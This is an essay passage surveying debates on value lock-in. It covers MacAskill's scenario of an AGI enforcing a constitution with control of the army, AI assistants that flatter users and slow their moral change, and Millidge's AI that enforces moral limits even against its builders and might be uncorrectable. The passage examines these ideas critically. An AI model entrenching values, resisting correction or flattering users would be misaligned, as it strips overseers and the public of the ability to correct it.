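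Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar plea to AI developers. He would prefer a competent international effort to manage the arrival of very powerful AI, but he doesn't expect one, so a few developers may have to use such an AI to stop anyone from destroying the world. Soares wants them to do that and then hand the question of how to shape the future to some healthy process, without leaving their own "fingerprints" on the result. He would prefer a short period of reflection if that were enough.

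One of Soares's readers objected that no such process is neutral, any more than idealisation is, so the developers will influence the outcome whatever they do. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as people admitted it. That seems right, but Soares's distinction still matters, because designing an electoral system affects who will win but is very different from appointing the winner.

Soares is also reassured by the idea that people able to build such a machine safely would probably be wise enough to want room for moral growth. This reassurance relies too heavily on a correlation between engineering skill and self-restraint.

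Hanson's more basic worry is that a power strong enough to protect the long reflection through centuries of debate, and to limit competition between countries, would be strong enough to lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under free competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, and suspects that many people want to restrain competition because they fear their favourite values would lose.

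In the invented example, a guardian that removes a 20% risk of capture by others but has a 25% chance of never giving up power makes things worse. MacAskill could reply that without a guardian, the future would predictably go to whichever groups were best at fighting or multiplying. He denies that such success shows a society to be morally superior. Nobody knows how to estimate the two probabilities in this comparison, but people do have some experience of dividing power so that no single guardian holds all of it.

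In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) accepts that MacAskill and his allies have good intentions, but objects that in taking on this task they are presuming to act as humanity's partial legislators without anyone's consent. MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory. Many people don't, and Schliesser thinks real pluralism has to tolerate close-minded and morally cautious views too. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that people's basic interest is in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant. People who feel their conscience has been ignored tend to become indignant, and Schliesser expects them to resist.

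Future people can't consent to anything, including being left alone, so the objection about consent is stronger when made on behalf of people alive now. An Amish farmer may think that the important moral questions have already been answered, and want his grandchildren to live by the answers. He would see leaving those questions open as a moral judgment in itself, and one he disagrees with. The organisers of a long reflection could let his community stay out of the debate, but if they meant to act on the conclusions, he would still have to live in the resulting world.

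### Could anyone lock values in?

The history of constitutions suggests that nobody could entrench a set of values for thousands of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that past failures are a poor guide to what will be possible. People who wanted to control the future have always died, and they couldn't determine what their successors would value or create institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could remove all three obstacles.

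MacAskill describes how a dominant government might preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would build an AGI that understood the constitution and aimed to enforce it, then give that AGI control of the army and police, or make their robots obey it. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places in case somebody destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

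Other technologies could have similar effects. If the technology had existed, Stalin might have copied his mind into machines and filled the Politburo with the copies. A regime could design citizens who sincerely supported it, so it wouldn't need to spy on them. A zealot could alter his own brain so that no evidence would shake his faith. If stars turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them.

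MacAskill uses "lock-in" in a fairly weak sense, which he takes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Values are locked in when powerful people or machines could once have adopted a wide range of values, but will very probably never adopt any outside a much smaller range. Values can still change a good deal within that smaller range. He isn't confident that any lock-in will happen, but he thinks events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

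He also thinks a regime could secure itself forever in stages. Its leaders might make sure of ten years in power, use those to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. To take invented figures, if the risk is 5% in each stage, the regime has about a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk starts at 5% and halves at every stage, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

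Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last almost indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would probably meet competing aliens in about a billion years. One of Schliesser's readers, who lived in Wisconsin and thought its legislature was largely immune to the voters, was also suspicious. He found this kind of entrenchment easy to believe in, but not the step from "as far as I can predict" to forever. Another thought it narcissistic to suppose that society is malleable now and will soon be fixed for millions of years.

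Some also argue that competition will keep changing values, even among machines. A machine that builds only successors with exactly its own values has to check each new design carefully. A rival that accepts roughly similar successors can experiment and spread faster. Countries have sometimes gained influence this way, by founding colonies that later broke with them. The careful machine could act like its rival for now and return to its own values later, but only if it could keep those values intact with little effort. One defender of the argument claims only that it has at least a 30% chance of being right.

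This argument is strongest where there are many competitors, but MacAskill worries most about a world where one group has already defeated the others. The argument is also compatible with some things lasting. After hundreds of millions of years of fierce competition, animals still have features inherited from early ancestors.

If lock-in is possible, the argument for sparing the oak wood is also an argument for delay, since people can still lock in their values later but can't undo a lock-in. The exception is when waiting might mean losing the chance. As MacAskill points out, a liberal government may think it reckless not to lock in its values if fascists could come to power later, and a fascist government will reason the same way about liberals.

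### Assistants that remember who you were

People might also slow moral change without meaning to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that both learns and influences its user's values.

In the model, a person's values are a point in a space with sixty dimensions. Another point represents the values that would serve her best in present conditions, and it moves as conditions change. At each step she explores a little at random, moves towards the average of her neighbours, and gets closer to the best point by learning from experience. Her assistant pulls her towards its estimate of her values, which is always slightly out of date because it is a running average of the values she has held.

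Suppose conditions change at a constant speed v. Leaving out the neighbours and the random exploration, she ends up following the best point at a distance of

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ),

where w is how quickly she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences her, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. With the default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, and α and λ both 0.1), she is 0.04 behind without the assistant's influence and 0.08 behind with it. If the assistant's influence is five times as strong, she is 0.24 behind.

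Tomašev and his co-authors also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People whose assistants had little influence recovered quickly. People whose assistants had a lot of influence were still far from the best point when the simulation ended 120 steps later, and still used their assistants heavily. This is because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, whether or not either is suited to the world. If the assistant flatters its user, she is even less likely to notice the problem.

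Much of what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is delay. In their equations, once conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture of a person's values comes to match them and no longer holds them back. The delay could still be serious, especially if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose, for simplicity, that institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn from experience. Without assistants, society then changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with a third of that speed with the default assistants and a seventh with the stronger ones.

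Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence, and updates its picture faster, when its user's values are far from those best suited to present conditions. In practice, the assistant would need some way to tell which values those are. They also assume that people should move towards those values, and their proof that any fixed amount of influence does harm depends on that assumption. If conditions came to reward people for informing on their neighbours, then by the same equations assistants would help their users stay decent for longer. They acknowledge that their model can't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that an attachment to past values might protect people if human rights were eroding.

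The simulated population also never has children or loses anyone, so the model is a poor guide to change over several generations.

### A crowd that learns from itself

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider an AI system that learns what its many users believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from them again.

Their mathematical model has N members, an AI adviser and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new measurement with some random error, but the people never talk to each other. The adviser combines their beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what she told the adviser earlier, so she counts her own belief twice. This makes her too confident, and the adviser then includes her overconfident belief in what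 it announces to everyone else.

The outcome depends on how much weight the adviser gives to each person's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives to the adviser's (λ₂). If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With a hundred people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly more than 0.1. In simulations where the left-hand side was 0.9, the group approached the right number. At 1.1, every simulated group settled on a wrong one.

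A system with millions of users won't necessarily lead them into error, because people may trust each source less as the number of people behind it grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the adviser learns independently of its users.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people and the authority they consulted. They discussed questions from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population would benefit future generations. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme, even when opinions had started out balanced. But since the same model played everybody, the results may reflect the model's tendencies more than how people behave.

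They also looked for signs of this in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, particularly ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over time, these ideas became less varied among people using GPT-4, as they had predicted, but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. After each of three updates to the models, the trend in variety turned downwards. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They aren't certain why the drops happened. A loss of variety also falls far short of lock-in, and people may use a chatbot for different things after an update without changing what they believe.

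The two models give conflicting advice about how closely an AI system should follow its users. A personal assistant holds its user back less if it learns faster, but a shared adviser is more likely to lead all its users into error if it gives more weight to what they tell it. Learning speed and weight aren't quite the same thing, but a company that trains one system on everyone's conversations and also tailors it to each person would have to worry about both.

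It is also harder to say what would count as an error about values. Qiu and colleagues can tell that a group has gone wrong because they chose the number it was trying to estimate. If a population came to agree about euthanasia in this way, there would be no such number to check. We could still object that people were mistaking their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent support. That is a good reason to distrust their agreement even if they happen to be right.

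### Millidge on fidelity and plasticity

In 2026, Beren Millidge, who writes about AI alignment, made a proposal meant to avoid both lock-in and drift. He describes a trade-off between fidelity to present values, plasticity (the capacity to change them), and uncertainty about which values are right.

Millidge would have the AI protect the conditions people need to go on thinking about ethics, along with a minimum level of welfare for every being that matters morally. Within those limits, the AI would treat many moral views as possibly correct and become more confident in one only when new arguments or experiences justified it. He borrows this rule from the principle of maximum entropy in statistics, which is to assume no more than the evidence supports. He doesn't want the AI to work out the right answer and impose it, as it might under coherent extrapolated volition, and he doesn't expect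 the inquiry to end, as a long reflection might.

The statistical rule can't determine what counts as evidence in ethics, or how plausible each moral view is to begin with. Millidge leaves the first question open and suggests starting from our existing moral beliefs. He also admits that the limits contain moral claims, though he hopes people from many traditions could accept them. The AI would have to enforce these limits against anyone who tried to break them, including its builders. If the limits turned out to be wrong, someone who discovered the mistake might be unable to correct it, however many people she persuaded.
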